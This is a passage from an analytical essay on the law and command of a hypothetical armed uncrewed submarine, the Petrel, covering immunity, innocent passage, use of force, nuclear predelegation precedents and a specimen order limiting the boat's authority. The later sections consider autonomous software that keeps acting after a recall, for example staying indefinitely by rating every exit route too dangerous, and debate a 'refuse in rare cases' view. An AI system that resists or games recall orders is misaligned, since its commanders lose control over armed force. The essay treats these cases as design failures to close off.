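| A ship | Disputed, because the Convention does not define the word |
| that belongs to the armed forces | Yes |
| with external marks showing its nationality | Only if the navy paints them on, which it may not want to do on a boat built to hide |
| under the command of a commissioned officer on the service list | Only if an officer can command it from ashore, with twelve hours between messages |
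| manned by a crew under military discipline | Only if people ashore count as its crew |

Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, conclude that an uncrewed vessel cannot be a warship under current law, even if it is a ship. They think remote control stretches the idea of command, and that the requirement for a warship to be "manned by a crew" excludes a vessel with nobody aboard. They accept that the criteria may become less strict over time.

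Klein (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles within the International Law Framework to Enhance Maritime Security*, is more open to treating an uncrewed vessel as a warship, especially if somebody steers it remotely. The operator could then be its commander or its crew. This helps the *Petrel* very little, since nobody steers it. Its navy could point to the officer who signed the departure orders, who is commissioned, on the service list and answerable for the boat. That arguably serves the purpose of the old definition of a warship, which was to ensure that a state was responsible for an armed ship, but the *Petrel* would still have no crew.

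Whether the *Petrel* is a ship depends on the treaty. The Law of the Sea convention calls for every ship to have a master and a qualified crew, which suggests that its drafters had only crewed vessels in mind. The main treaty on pollution from ships covers any vessel in the sea, including submersibles and floating platforms. The rules for preventing collisions cover craft that can serve as transport on water, but Schmitt and Goddard think they do not apply to submerged vehicles, because they regulate traffic on the surface. There are reasons for these differences, since a broad definition helps a treaty prevent oil spills, while a state that gives foreign ships a right to pass its coast may want fewer craft to count as ships.

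Imura, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, notes that a vessel's legal status under the Convention also varies widely depending on whether a navy operates it as a warship, as a non-commercial government vessel or as an accessory to a conventional warship. According to The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023), the law seems to be moving towards letting each state decide which of its vessels to register as ships and list as warships. Other states can then object, or show their disagreement by how they treat the vessel when they encounter it. An extra-large submarine is easier to classify as a ship than a small glider, because it looks more like what most people would call a ship.

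### The American claim of immunity

The United States claims sovereign immunity for its uncrewed vessels whether or not they are warships. A US naval handbook of 2007 describes them as "sovereign immune craft" if they are engaged only in government, non-commercial service, regardless of what launched them. Germany's naval manual is narrower, extending immunity to an uncrewed vessel only insofar as an immune ship controls it. The *Petrel* sailed from port and takes its orders from headquarters ashore, so it would have no immunity under the German rule.

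According to SCSPI, a later edition of the American handbook goes further. It requires an uncrewed vessel that will take part in hostilities to be either designated as a warship or launched from one, so that it acts as an extension of that warship. Under this edition, a vessel designated as a warship needs no commander or crew physically on board.

In an opinion piece published by SCSPI, the policy analyst Mark Valencia objects that calling a drone a warship does not make it one. The piece is not an official Chinese statement. Valencia adds that immunity under the Convention belongs to warships and government *ships*. In his reading, a ship must transport something, and most American drones do not. He also complains that the United States is reinterpreting a treaty it has never ratified.

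He is right that a navy cannot turn a boat into a warship by relabelling it. The argument about transport may work against a small glider that measures salinity, but it is weak against the Orca, whose payload module holds 8 tonnes. The United States has not ratified the Convention, but it relies on customary law, the rules that bind states because they generally follow them and accept them as law, and it regards most of the Convention's navigation rules as custom.

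An uncrewed submarine can also be immune without being a ship. Schmitt and Goddard think the American claim is sound for a vessel that belongs to a state and does only non-commercial work, because state property in general is immune, a principle they call "well-established, if poorly understood". Other specialists in the law of armed conflict reach the same conclusion. The Strategist considers the point not entirely settled for vessels that are not ships. The *Petrel* is probably immune however it is classified, though a government that wanted to keep it could argue otherwise.

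The rule would protect the other side's boats too. If an American boat near Hainan is immune, so is a Chinese one near Hawaii.

### What the coastal state may demand

Immunity does not entitle the *Petrel* to be 8 miles from another state's coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which means they may cross it as long as they do not harm the peace, good order or security of the coastal state. Article 20 requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface there and show their flag. The phrase "other underwater vehicles" covers the *Petrel* even if it is not a ship.

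The boat has therefore broken Article 20, but lawyers disagree about how serious that is. On one view, travelling submerged breaks a rule of navigation but does not by itself make the passage hostile, because Article 19 does not include it in the list of activities that do. On the other, the manner of passage also matters, because a coastal state cannot check that a submarine is harmless without seeing it. Even the milder view does little to help the *Petrel*, because passage must be continuous and expeditious, and a boat sent to watch a strait is not travelling through it. If the boat is still recording the coastal state's ships, that is probably a listed activity too, since Article 19 includes collecting information to the prejudice of a state's defence.

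The *Petrel* would have more freedom to stay submerged in a narrower strait. Where territorial seas cover a strait from shore to shore, vessels have a right of transit passage, and a submarine may exercise it in its normal mode, which can be under water. That right does not apply in the coastal waters of the *Petrel*'s strait if the open corridor down the middle is about as convenient a route.

The Convention gives the coastal state modest remedies. Under Article 30, the coastal state may require a warship to leave at once if the ship breaks the state's rules on passage and disregards a request to comply. Under Article 31, the flag state (the state whose flag the vessel flies) is responsible for any loss or damage. If the *Petrel* tears a fishing net or severs a cable, its government is responsible. Article 31 has no exception for a vessel that missed its orders.

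Article 25 lets the coastal state take the "necessary steps" against ships in general to prevent passage that is not innocent. Klein notes that these steps would still have to respect immunity, and Schmitt and Goddard find it hard to imagine what a coastal state could do to an immune government vessel beyond asking it to leave. So whether the *Petrel* is a warship or an ordinary government vessel hardly changes what the patrol craft may do in peacetime. In either case, the captain may tell the *Petrel* to surface, and then to leave.

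### Whether force may follow

The Convention does not specify what happens if the intruder stays. James Kraska, a specialist in maritime law, denies that a state can invoke self-defence merely to compel a submarine to leave. But Rob McLaughlin, another specialist in the field, allows that a submerged uncrewed intruder might justify force.

The case for restraint rests on the UN Charter, which permits self-defence against an armed attack. The *Petrel*, lying quietly 8 miles offshore, has trespassed and perhaps spied, but it has not attacked anyone. The United States holds that any illegal use of force, however minor, can justify self-defence, but the *Petrel* has used none. The answer would change if it began laying mines, though the patrol craft may have no way to tell.

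The case for force rests partly on the coastal state's sovereignty in these waters. A right to expel an intruder is worth little if the intruder can ignore it, and an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to question, warn or arrest. Sinking one also kills no crew, so force that would be disproportionate against a crewed submarine might be proportionate here. The absence of a crew is a good reason to prefer attacking machines to attacking people, but it is not a legal ground for attacking at all.

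Sweden and Norway have used force against what they took to be submerged intruders. In November 1972 the Norwegian navy spent about two weeks hunting a suspected submarine in the Sognefjord with depth charges and other weapons, and in 1983 it fired anti-submarine rockets at another suspected intruder near the Hardangerfjord. In October 1982 Swedish forces dropped depth charges and set off mines around Hårsfjärden, near a naval base south of Stockholm. No submarine surfaced in any of these hunts, and investigators still disagree about whether one was at Hårsfjärden and, if so, whose it was. Sweden nevertheless loosened its rules in 1983 to let its forces use weapons more readily. When it searched the Stockholm archipelago again in 2014, its supreme commander said publicly that the navy was prepared to use weapons to force an intruder to the surface.

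Sweden responded differently to the one submarine it definitely found. In October 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near the naval base at Karlskrona. Because it was stuck on a rock in plain view, the Swedes did not need depth charges. They surrounded it, questioned its captain, and let it go after about ten days.

These cases are better evidence of what coastal states will do than of what the law allows. Most of the hunts took place in fjords and archipelagos that are largely internal waters, where foreign ships have no general right of innocent passage and the state's authority is about as complete as on land. The *Petrel* is in the territorial sea, so the coastal state has a weaker claim against it. No government protested that Sweden or Norway had fired on its submarine, because protesting would have meant admitting that the submarine was there. The lack of protest is therefore weak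 evidence of whether other states thought the force lawful.

### Eight miles offshore

The captain's first step is a warning, but the *Petrel* may not receive or understand it. Radio is useless for warning a submerged boat. Navies use underwater telephones, which send speech as sound, but the *Petrel* would need a suitable receiver and software that could understand a foreign officer. There is no standard sound signal for ordering an uncrewed vehicle to surface and leave.

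Small explosions are the traditional alternative, but a crew can mistake them for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States told Moscow that its ships would drop four or five harmless charges as a signal for submarines to surface. The submarine commanders apparently never received the message, and the charges felt like an attack to the men on B-59. The *Petrel*'s software could make the same mistake. If its navy had carelessly authorised it to fire in self-defence, it might respond to the warning with a torpedo.

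Article 30 applies to a warship that "disregards" a request, and a submarine that could not receive the request has arguably not disregarded it. The rules on hot pursuit, which allow a state to chase a foreign ship out of its waters and arrest it, are a useful comparison. Klein explains that the pursuer must first signal the ship to stop from a distance at which it can see or hear the signal, and that lawyers now accept radio as well. Hot pursuit does not apply to immune vessels, but the principle that a demand counts only if it has a fair chance of being received is sensible.

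The coastal state can reply that it should not have to study foreign software before defending its waters, and that the *Petrel*'s owner chose to send a boat that nobody nearby can talk to and should bear the consequences. This is a convincing argument for making the owner pay, but a much less convincing one for opening fire, because silence from an uncrewed boat is poor evidence of what it is about to do.

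Suppose that one intruder in ten is hostile, and that hostile intruders ignore demands 95% of the time. Harmless crewed submarines ignore them 20% of the time, but harmless uncrewed ones do so 90% of the time, because most of them hear nothing. After an unanswered demand, the chance that the intruder is hostile is

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.18) ≈ 35% if it has a crew

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.81) ≈ 10% if it does not

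With these invented figures, silence more than triples the suspicion that a crewed submarine is hostile but hardly changes it for the *Petrel*. Silence is weak evidence against any uncrewed boat when harmless ones are nearly as silent as hostile ones.

**Contacting the flag state** is more promising, if the captain's government can guess which state that is. The *Petrel*'s navy can send an order that the boat will recognise, but the boat won't receive it until its next antenna time, which may be twelve hours away. It then needs 80 minutes to cover the 4 miles to the line at 3 knots. The *Petrel* therefore couldn't meet a one-hour deadline even if it obeyed instantly, but 14 hours would cover one normal cycle.

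The flag state has to decide whether to admit the boat is its own. Admitting it reveals a breach of Article 20, and perhaps of the agreement to pull back, but denying it makes it awkward to complain later if the patrol craft sinks or keeps the boat. The navy should normally admit it, give the boat's expected course and state that the torpedoes are locked, although the coastal state will have to trust the navy about the torpedoes. It would help if the two governments had agreed before the crisis on a telephone number and what wording to use.

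The next step is **obstruction**. In 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to push them out of Soviet waters. The following year the two governments agreed that all warships have a right of innocent passage, whatever their armament. Bumping hardly works on a submerged boat, but the patrol craft can follow the *Petrel* with active sonar, keep other ships away from it, or try to foul its propeller. Fouling the propeller would stop the boat in the waters it is supposed to leave. Jamming its satellite link would be worse, because its own navy would use that link to order it out.

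**Capture** would violate immunity on most views, but a state may be tempted to try it if the boat surfaces with a dead battery. Boarding rules assume that somebody is aboard. Klein quotes a colleague, Craig Allen, on the difficulty of boarding a vessel with no master to answer questions about nationality, steer it alongside or produce its papers. The boarding party would find a sealed hull containing two torpedoes. A navy that leaves its boats unmarked for secrecy also weakens its best argument for getting them back, because the coastal state might treat an unmarked boat as stateless and hold it until somebody claimed it.

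Another state should not attack the *Petrel* unless there is a sign that it is about to do harm, such as turning towards a ship and then preparing to launch, or dropping objects into a shipping lane. Being silent and in the wrong place is not enough. Nor is carrying torpedoes, because nearly every warship that exercises innocent passage carries weapons.

The captain also has to be sure that nobody is aboard. The US Navy's Dry Combat Submersible, which carries two crew and eight divers, is about 12 metres long, the same as Excalibur. A patrol craft captain who assumes that a small, slow, silent contact is a drone and fires on it could kill ten people.

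In this case the *Petrel* is drifting, it has done nothing but fail to answer, and its owner might be reachable by telephone. The captain ought to follow it, warn shipping, and hold fire. Those fourteen hours will be uncomfortable, particularly if the coastal state already suspects that the withdrawal was a trick.

### The glider that China took in 2016

On 15 December 2016 Chinese forces seized an American uncrewed vehicle 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. The USNS *Bowditch*, a government survey ship, had been using it to measure temperature, salinity and the speed of sound, data that help navies find submarines. The United States demanded it back and called it a "sovereign immune vessel". China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. It returned the vehicle about five days later.

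The incident took place well outside China's territorial sea, so China could not rely on a coastal state's power to expel intruders. The type of vehicle is slightly unclear, because Schmitt and Goddard call it an underwater vehicle but also give it as an example of a wave glider, which floats on the surface. The type would have affected which rules of navigation applied, but not the American claim to immunity, which covers both.

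The return was at most a partial success for immunity, because China had five days to examine the vehicle and gave it back without accepting the legal claim. The United States has also accused Iran of violating immunity by seizing a US uncrewed vessel. But when Indonesian fishers caught gliders that were thought to be Chinese, China apparently did not protest, according to The Strategist. China may not believe that gliders are immune, or it may not have wanted to admit that they were its own. When states stay quiet about such losses, it is harder for a firm rule to develop.

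The episode suggests that a coastal state may well prefer capturing an uncrewed boat like the *Petrel* to sinking it, because it can study the boat and then trade it back. But the American glider was unarmed, and the survey ship that operated it could report the seizure. If the *Petrel* disappeared between antenna times, its navy might not know for twelve hours that it was gone, and might not know for much longer whether somebody had taken it.

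### If the two states are at war

War removes most of these difficulties for the patrol craft's captain. Immunity does not protect one belligerent's military vessels from the other. An enemy military submarine, with or without a crew, is a lawful target, and the captain may attack it without first asking it to leave. The captain may also capture it as booty of war, and it then becomes the property of the captor's state. The captain must still take precautions for nearby civilians, and must not treat a neutral state's survey vehicle as an enemy's merely because both are uncrewed.

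Warship status matters more in war than in peace, but mostly for the *Petrel*'s own navy. In an international armed conflict, only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, the most important of which is the right to attack. If the *Petrel* is not a warship, using its torpedoes might be unlawful, even against an enemy destroyer, but the destroyer could lawfully sink it. This explains why the American handbook calls for an armed boat to be either designated as a warship or launched from one.

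Other experts would drop the argument about warships and ask whether the boat belongs to the armed forces, bears military markings, and has people under military discipline controlling or deploying it. They count setting a mission's objectives and limits in advance as control. The *Petrel* would pass that test if its navy had painted military markings on it.

The coast might also belong to a neutral state. Warring navies may not use neutral waters as a base or a refuge, and their vessels may normally spend no more than 24 hours passing through. A *Petrel* that entered these waters just after raising its antenna, and then missed the next message, would have been there for the full 24 hours before it could receive an order to leave. The neutral state must use the means it has to prevent such violations, so it might have to act against the boat even if it would rather ignore it.

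### Whether an empty boat provokes less retaliation

A coastal government considering sinking the *Petrel* will think about how the other side would respond. The other side may do little, because no crew would have died.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested the same idea with aircraft. He ran war games in which groups of national security professionals responded to an opponent shooting down one of their side's aircraft during a crisis. Some groups lost a drone, and others lost an aircraft with people aboard. The groups that lost a drone tended to escalate less. He then ran a survey experiment, which supported the same conclusion.

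In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes and then called them off. He said he had been told that about 150 people might die, and that this was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. His explanation doesn't establish what he would have done if a pilot had died. The war games are useful for that comparison because they change only whether there is a crew and keep the rest of the crisis the same.

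The finding may not transfer fully to submarines. The loss of an aircraft is usually obvious within minutes, but a navy may not know for days whether its submarine was sunk, captured or broken. An uncrewed submarine may also be expensive, carry secrets and belong to a small fleet. If the navy has listed it as a warship to protect it, the government may find it harder to treat the loss as minor.

Uncrewed submarines can make a strait more dangerous even if each loss is less likely to provoke retaliation. If commanders send uncrewed boats where they would never send a crew, and coastal states shoot at them more readily, there will be more incidents. Suppose that sinking a crewed submarine has a 30% chance of leading to a retaliatory strike and sinking an uncrewed one has a 10% chance. Over a decade, one crewed sinking would lead to an average of 0.3 strikes, while four uncrewed sinkings would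 lead to 0.4.

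## Setting limits on authority to act in extreme circumstances

Much of the trouble in the strait comes from a few sentences in the *Petrel*'s departure orders. They authorize the boat to fire on any ship laying mines in the lane and require it to keep tracking such a ship even after a recall. The drafter could have written narrower orders, and people who disagree about obedience might still agree on most of the wording.

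If a navy gives a boat authority to act without orders in an emergency, the grant must specify which facts trigger it, which acts it permits, which targets it excludes, where it applies, when it expires, how a later order affects it, what records the boat keeps, and who signs it. Governments have drafted similar grants for nuclear weapons, and some of the text is now public.

### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

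In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised instructions that would let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they could not reach him. Historians call this predelegation. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers, lists the attacks that could trigger it: a submarine firing missiles at the United States, an attack on a "major U.S. force", a major assault on foreign territory that such forces occupied, or a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Minor clashes could not trigger it. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or his stand-in.

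Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself because he feared that a commander might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower also did not want them to pass the authority down without his specific approval, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe.

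The orders to individual commanders are public only with heavy deletions. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* limits nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity" and requires the commander to try every means of communication first. Once he has established that communication is impossible, he may assume that the United States has been attacked. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the nuclear bomber force, looks stricter because its surviving text refers to both an authenticated attack and lost contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers.

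Lost contact is a poor trigger for delegated authority if contact also fails on ordinary days. Radio links between Washington and the Pacific commander's headquarters in Hawaii regularly went down, so by later accounts Admiral Harry Felt held the authority to approve a nuclear strike for part of every day. He also passed it to subordinates who often lost contact with Hawaii, although Eisenhower had wanted to control such delegation. The papers suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

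### The prime minister's letters

The British letters to submarine captains cover a narrower emergency, in which a strike has destroyed the government. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once responsible for nuclear command policy, explains in *United Kingdom* that only the sitting prime minister knows what the letter contains, and that a captain may open it only after a long series of steps. No electronic lock enforces this, because the submarine has to be able to launch after London has been destroyed.

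The current steps are secret. Under a 1983 procedure, a captain first opened a letter from the fleet's commander-in-chief, which set out when he could open the prime minister's letter. He could open it after an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all British naval transmissions had stopped for four hours. The four-hour test would not work for the *Petrel*, which does not listen continuously.

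According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), a nuclear planner told the historian Peter Hennessy that the letter could instruct the captain to join the Americans, sail to Australia, retaliate, or "use your own judgement". Forces News also lists not retaliating. In the *Petrel*'s orders, "use your own judgement" would leave the whole decision to the software.

A prime minister's letter stays in force until the next prime minister's letter reaches the boat, so a submarine on patrol can carry the wishes of somebody who has left office. Once the replacement arrives, officials destroy the old letter unopened. Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* quotes a defence ministry reply confirming that it keeps no obsolete letters. Destroying them keeps their contents secret, but an inquiry into an uncrewed boat would need every version of its orders.

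The most serious flaw in the comparison is that an uncrewed submarine's software can apply only the letter of its instructions, whereas people can also apply the spirit. Eisenhower's commanders and the British captains could ask whether a report made sense or whether the radio was simply broken. Eisenhower even asked his deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders so that they would be of "one mind" on the letter and spirit of the instructions.

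Predelegation also had a different purpose, which was to allow retaliation even if an enemy cut off the president. Commanders therefore had to gain authority when they lost contact. There is no comparable reason to let an uncrewed submarine watching a strait in peacetime become more dangerous when it loses contact.

### Where each limit can fail

A general can decide whether a force is "major", but a boat's **trigger** must be something its sensors can measure, such as three objects entering the water from one ship within an hour. Requiring a second type of sensor to confirm the ship's position protects against a single fault, but an innocent ship, such as a buoy tender replacing navigation marks, could still fit the description.

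The submarine should be forbidden from doing anything not on its list of permitted acts. Even mild acts can go wrong. If the submarine follows a ship closely, the ship's crew may think it is lining up a torpedo shot, and a mistaken radio warning about mines could close the strait for days.

Excluded targets would include hospital ships, ferries and fishing boats. The exclusion would protect only vessels the submarine can recognise, and a minelayer could broadcast a ferry's identity to avoid attack.

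An **area** limit depends on the boat's ability to determine its position. An undetected current of a tenth of a knot would carry the *Petrel* from the middle of its corridor into a country's territorial sea in 30 hours. The grant should therefore end when the boat's estimate of its position becomes too uncertain, although that estimate can also be wrong.

The rule on later orders must state who can cancel the authority. If it specifies only "the commander", the fleet commander and the officer on watch may each think the other has to send the recall.

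The boat should record the sensor data that met the trigger, the rule the software applied, and every message. These records could sink with the boat. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) suggests that ships also keep a tamper-resistant ledger of all authenticated messages. In the paper's example, an enemy captures a boat, makes it attack a neutral ship, and blames a rogue commander. The ledger would show that no commander gave the order, but the neutral state might not trust a ledger kept by the boat's owner.

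Finally, the commander who signs the grant of authority may change jobs during a long patrol, and a successor who has not read it cannot supervise its use. Eisenhower's rule of showing the instructions to nobody would make this problem worse.

### Expiring authority

Expiring authority reverses Eisenhower's arrangement, under which commanders gained authority when contact failed and lost it when contact returned. A boat with expiring authority loses it if contact fails for long enough.

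A permission to fire that lapses on the thirtieth day is a weak limit if a recall on the nineteenth does not get through. The navy could instead renew the permission at every antenna time. If the permission survives *n* − 1 missed renewals and lapses at the *n*th, and each renewal fails independently with probability *q*, then

chance that the next *n* renewals all fail = *q*ⁿ

longest time the permission can outlast the last renewal = 12*n* hours

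If *q* is 0.2, a 12-hour permission has a 20% chance of lapsing by accident at the next renewal. The chance is 4% for a 24-hour permission, which lapses only after two failures in a row, and 0.8% for a 36-hour permission, which lapses only after three. Longer permissions make the boat more dependable for its commander, but also let it act for longer on a decision the commander has reversed.

How long a permission should last depends on what it allows. Twelve hours is reasonable for a peacetime permission to fire, because an accidental lapse does little harm. Permission to follow and record a ship could last 36 hours. Permission to warn a tanker about mines need not expire at all, because an out-of-date warning is unlikely to kill anyone.

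If the submarine's authority to fire expires unless renewed, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the renewal signals, which may be unacceptable in war. The clock that times the expiry can also fail, so the torpedoes should lock if the clock loses power.

A less obvious failure is that an officer ashore, bored after the first dozen renewals, may renew the permission without thinking or write a program to do it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement. Renewal should require the officer to enter current information, such as the state of the negotiations.

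### Orders that people and machines can read

The Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control project is the most developed public attempt to write such limits in a form software can check. Raytheon, an arms manufacturer, funded the 2020 study by Brutzman and colleagues. Their method has three steps, which planners repeat until the order is ready.

Planners first divide the mission into phases. Each phase has a goal and three possible outcomes: success, failure, or an exception, which includes breaking an ethical constraint or being about to break one. Each outcome leads to a stated next phase. Planners write the mission in a structured language with naval terms such as "patrol" and "rendezvous". *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) gives a sample order in which a vehicle searches area A, takes samples there if the search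 succeeds, and moves to area B if the search fails. An officer should be able to read such an order and say that a human team could carry it out.

Software then converts the order into logical statements and checks them against general rules, such as the rule that a mission starts with exactly one goal. It looks for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Planners can also query the order, for example to list where each phase leads.

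Finally, the planners run the mission in a simulator that models the vehicle's physics. This can reveal faults that the logic missed.

The researchers restricted phases to a few outcomes after working on the school's first underwater vehicle, Phoenix. It used a richer logic to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning, and they found that they could not, in general, prove its missions correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of states and checked every possible outcome. With three outcomes per phase, an eight-phase mission without loops has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 paths, which a computer can check quickly.

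Brutzman and colleagues designed four scenarios of increasing difficulty.

| Scenario | What the vehicle does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Finds the sailor and stays close until rescue | Watch from the ship and take manual control if needed |
| Lifeboat tracking | Follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon, possibly out of contact | Decide its default behaviour beforehand and coordinate the rescue |
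| Pirate attack | Overtakes pirates chasing a merchant ship, warns them, and attacks if authorised | Confirm who is who, and order lethal force before the vehicle uses it |
| Hospital ship decoy | Detects a warship's electronic signals coming from a hospital ship | Confirm the identification and decide whether to permit an attack |

In one version of the hospital ship scenario, the vehicle reacts directly to the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the other, the vehicle has to check the ship's identity and get human permission, so it holds fire, reports the trick and searches for whoever is behind it.

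This resembles the *Petrel*'s problem, but the safeguard requires a human decision, which a submerged boat cannot obtain. Elsewhere in the study, Brutzman and colleagues allow people to give this authorisation in advance. If the *Petrel*'s navy did that, the hospital ship's safety would again depend on how well someone had drafted the authorisation.

The checks can show that an order is complete and free of contradictions in the terms the planners used. They could probably also show that a recall leads to withdrawal from every phase, but the study did not finish this part. It lists a human direction that overrides the vehicle's logic as one reason for a mission to stop, and leaves the precise wording of these stopping conditions to future work.

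The checks cannot show that the boat is able to follow the order. Two of Brutzman's rules require a vehicle to be able to recognise every constraint and accomplish every goal in its mission, and he marks both "Cannot be expressed in DL", the formal logic behind the checks. Another program could check them, but it would only confirm that someone had entered "can identify hospital ships" in a database. The checks also do not show that an order is lawful, since an order to sink every ferry in the lane could be consistent.

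Brutzman and colleagues are too confident in concluding that people can keep control of uncrewed systems over long times and distances. Their evidence is four mission designs and some simulation, and trials at sea are still to come.

### A specimen order for the *Petrel*

The peacetime order below drops the *Petrel*'s general permission to fire on minelayers, because its commander could hardly have ordered such an attack in person.

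1. **Trigger.** This authority begins when sonar records at least three objects entering the water from one ship in the shipping lane within an hour, and a second type of sensor confirms the ship's position.
2. **Permitted acts.** The boat may follow the ship at a distance of at least one mile, record it, and warn headquarters and other ships by radio.
3. **Torpedoes and excluded targets.** The torpedoes stay locked unless the fleet commander sends a release order naming one ship. No release covers a hospital ship, passenger ship, fishing boat or submerged contact.
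4. **Area.** The boat stays at least one mile from either territorial sea. If its position is uncertain by more than half a mile, it locks its torpedoes and leaves for the waiting area.
5. **Expiry.** A torpedo release lapses after 12 hours. Permission to follow and record lapses 36 hours after the last authenticated message, and the boat then leaves for the waiting area. Permission to warn does not lapse.
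6. **Later orders.** A genuine recall from the commander or fleet commander ends every permission except the permission to warn. It cancels any conflicting order, and the boat leaves by the safest route.
7. **Records.** The boat stores its sensor data, decisions and messages in two places, including an encrypted capsule that floats free if it sinks.
8. **Signature.** The commander signs. A successor signs within 24 hours of taking over, or headquarters recalls the boat.

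Two officers with this order and the sonar record could predict most of what the boat would do. The four cases from the nineteenth day still show some gaps.

If the recall never arrives because the antenna is down, the *Petrel* leaves 36 hours after its last message. Its torpedoes have been locked throughout. However, the order allows the boat to warn the tanker without requiring it to, using the phrase "*may* warn". With a patrol craft overhead, the software would have to weigh the tanker's safety against staying hidden, which is the kind of judgement the order was supposed to remove. Changing the phrase to "must warn" would remove that judgement, but it would also reveal the boat.

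If the recall arrives damaged, the boat checks it under its authentication rule, which sets a looser test for withdrawal orders. A message that fails even this test counts as missed, and the 36-hour clock keeps running.

Paragraph 6 cancels the earlier instruction to keep tracking a minelayer after a recall. If both are in the same file, a consistency check should detect the conflict before departure. But it would miss a tracking instruction in the fleet's standing orders that nobody had converted into the machine's language.

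In the last case, the software receives a genuine recall and calculates that staying would be better. The order doesn't allow the software to act on that calculation, so a boat that stayed would be malfunctioning. But the phrase "the safest route" leaves a loophole, because software that rated every route as too dangerous could stay indefinitely without refusing to leave. The paragraph should require the boat to start moving within an hour by the best route available.

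### Three ways to treat a later order

Paragraph 6 is where the three views on obedience still conflict. A navy could choose among these clauses:

- A genuine recall always ends the authority.
- A genuine recall ends the authority except during rescue or self-defence.
- A genuine recall ends the authority only after the boat has reported the situation and headquarters has answered.

| View | Recall always ends it | Except rescue or self-defence | Only after a report and an answer |
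|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | Gains a withdrawal the government can promise, but may abandon survivors | Keeps most recalls, but others can delay the boat by attacking it or faking distress | Gains a better-informed commander, but loses prompt recall |
| Authority given before departure may continue | Keeps the boat's authority while it is out of contact, but loses orders meant to outlast a recall | Gains room for duties the commander planned for, but has to define them tightly | Gains a check on hasty recalls, but lets old orders outrank new ones for hours |
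| Refuse in rare cases | Keeps only the chance to warn others | Can help people in the water, but cannot stay for a tanker that is still afloat | Gets its objection heard, but must leave if headquarters insists |

Even under Eisenhower's instructions, the Atlantic commander had to alert his crewed retaliatory forces that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. If commanders could accept a possible recall after a nuclear attack on their own country, it is hard to see why an uncrewed submarine on a peacetime patrol should need more freedom.

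The exception for rescue is worth keeping, with the torpedoes locked and the twelve-hour limit suggested earlier. The case for a self-defence exception is much weaker. A patrol craft could keep the *Petrel* in the strait by ramming it, because each attack would again permit the boat to stay. An uncrewed boat under attack can usually protect itself best by leaving, as the recall requires.

Waiting for an answer sounds moderate but causes long delays. Suppose the boat sends its report when it receives the recall and listens for the answer at later antenna times. If each attempt again fails with probability *q*, this adds an average of

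12 / (1 − *q*) hours

to the delay in receiving the recall. If every attempt works, the boat starts to leave after 18 hours on average instead of 6. If half of them fail, it is 42 hours instead of 18. The boat could keep its antenna up for a quick reply, but that would expose it for longer. A broken transmitter would be worse, because the boat could never report and the recall would never take effect.

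For a peacetime patrol, the best clause probably combines parts of all three. Under it, a genuine recall ends all authority to use force, and the boat starts to leave at once. On its way out, the boat reports the minelayer, and it may stop to help people in the water within the limits above. After reading the report, the commander can order the boat to return to the strait. That order may take twelve hours to arrive and the return another twelve, so a mistaken recall could leave the strait unwatched for a day.
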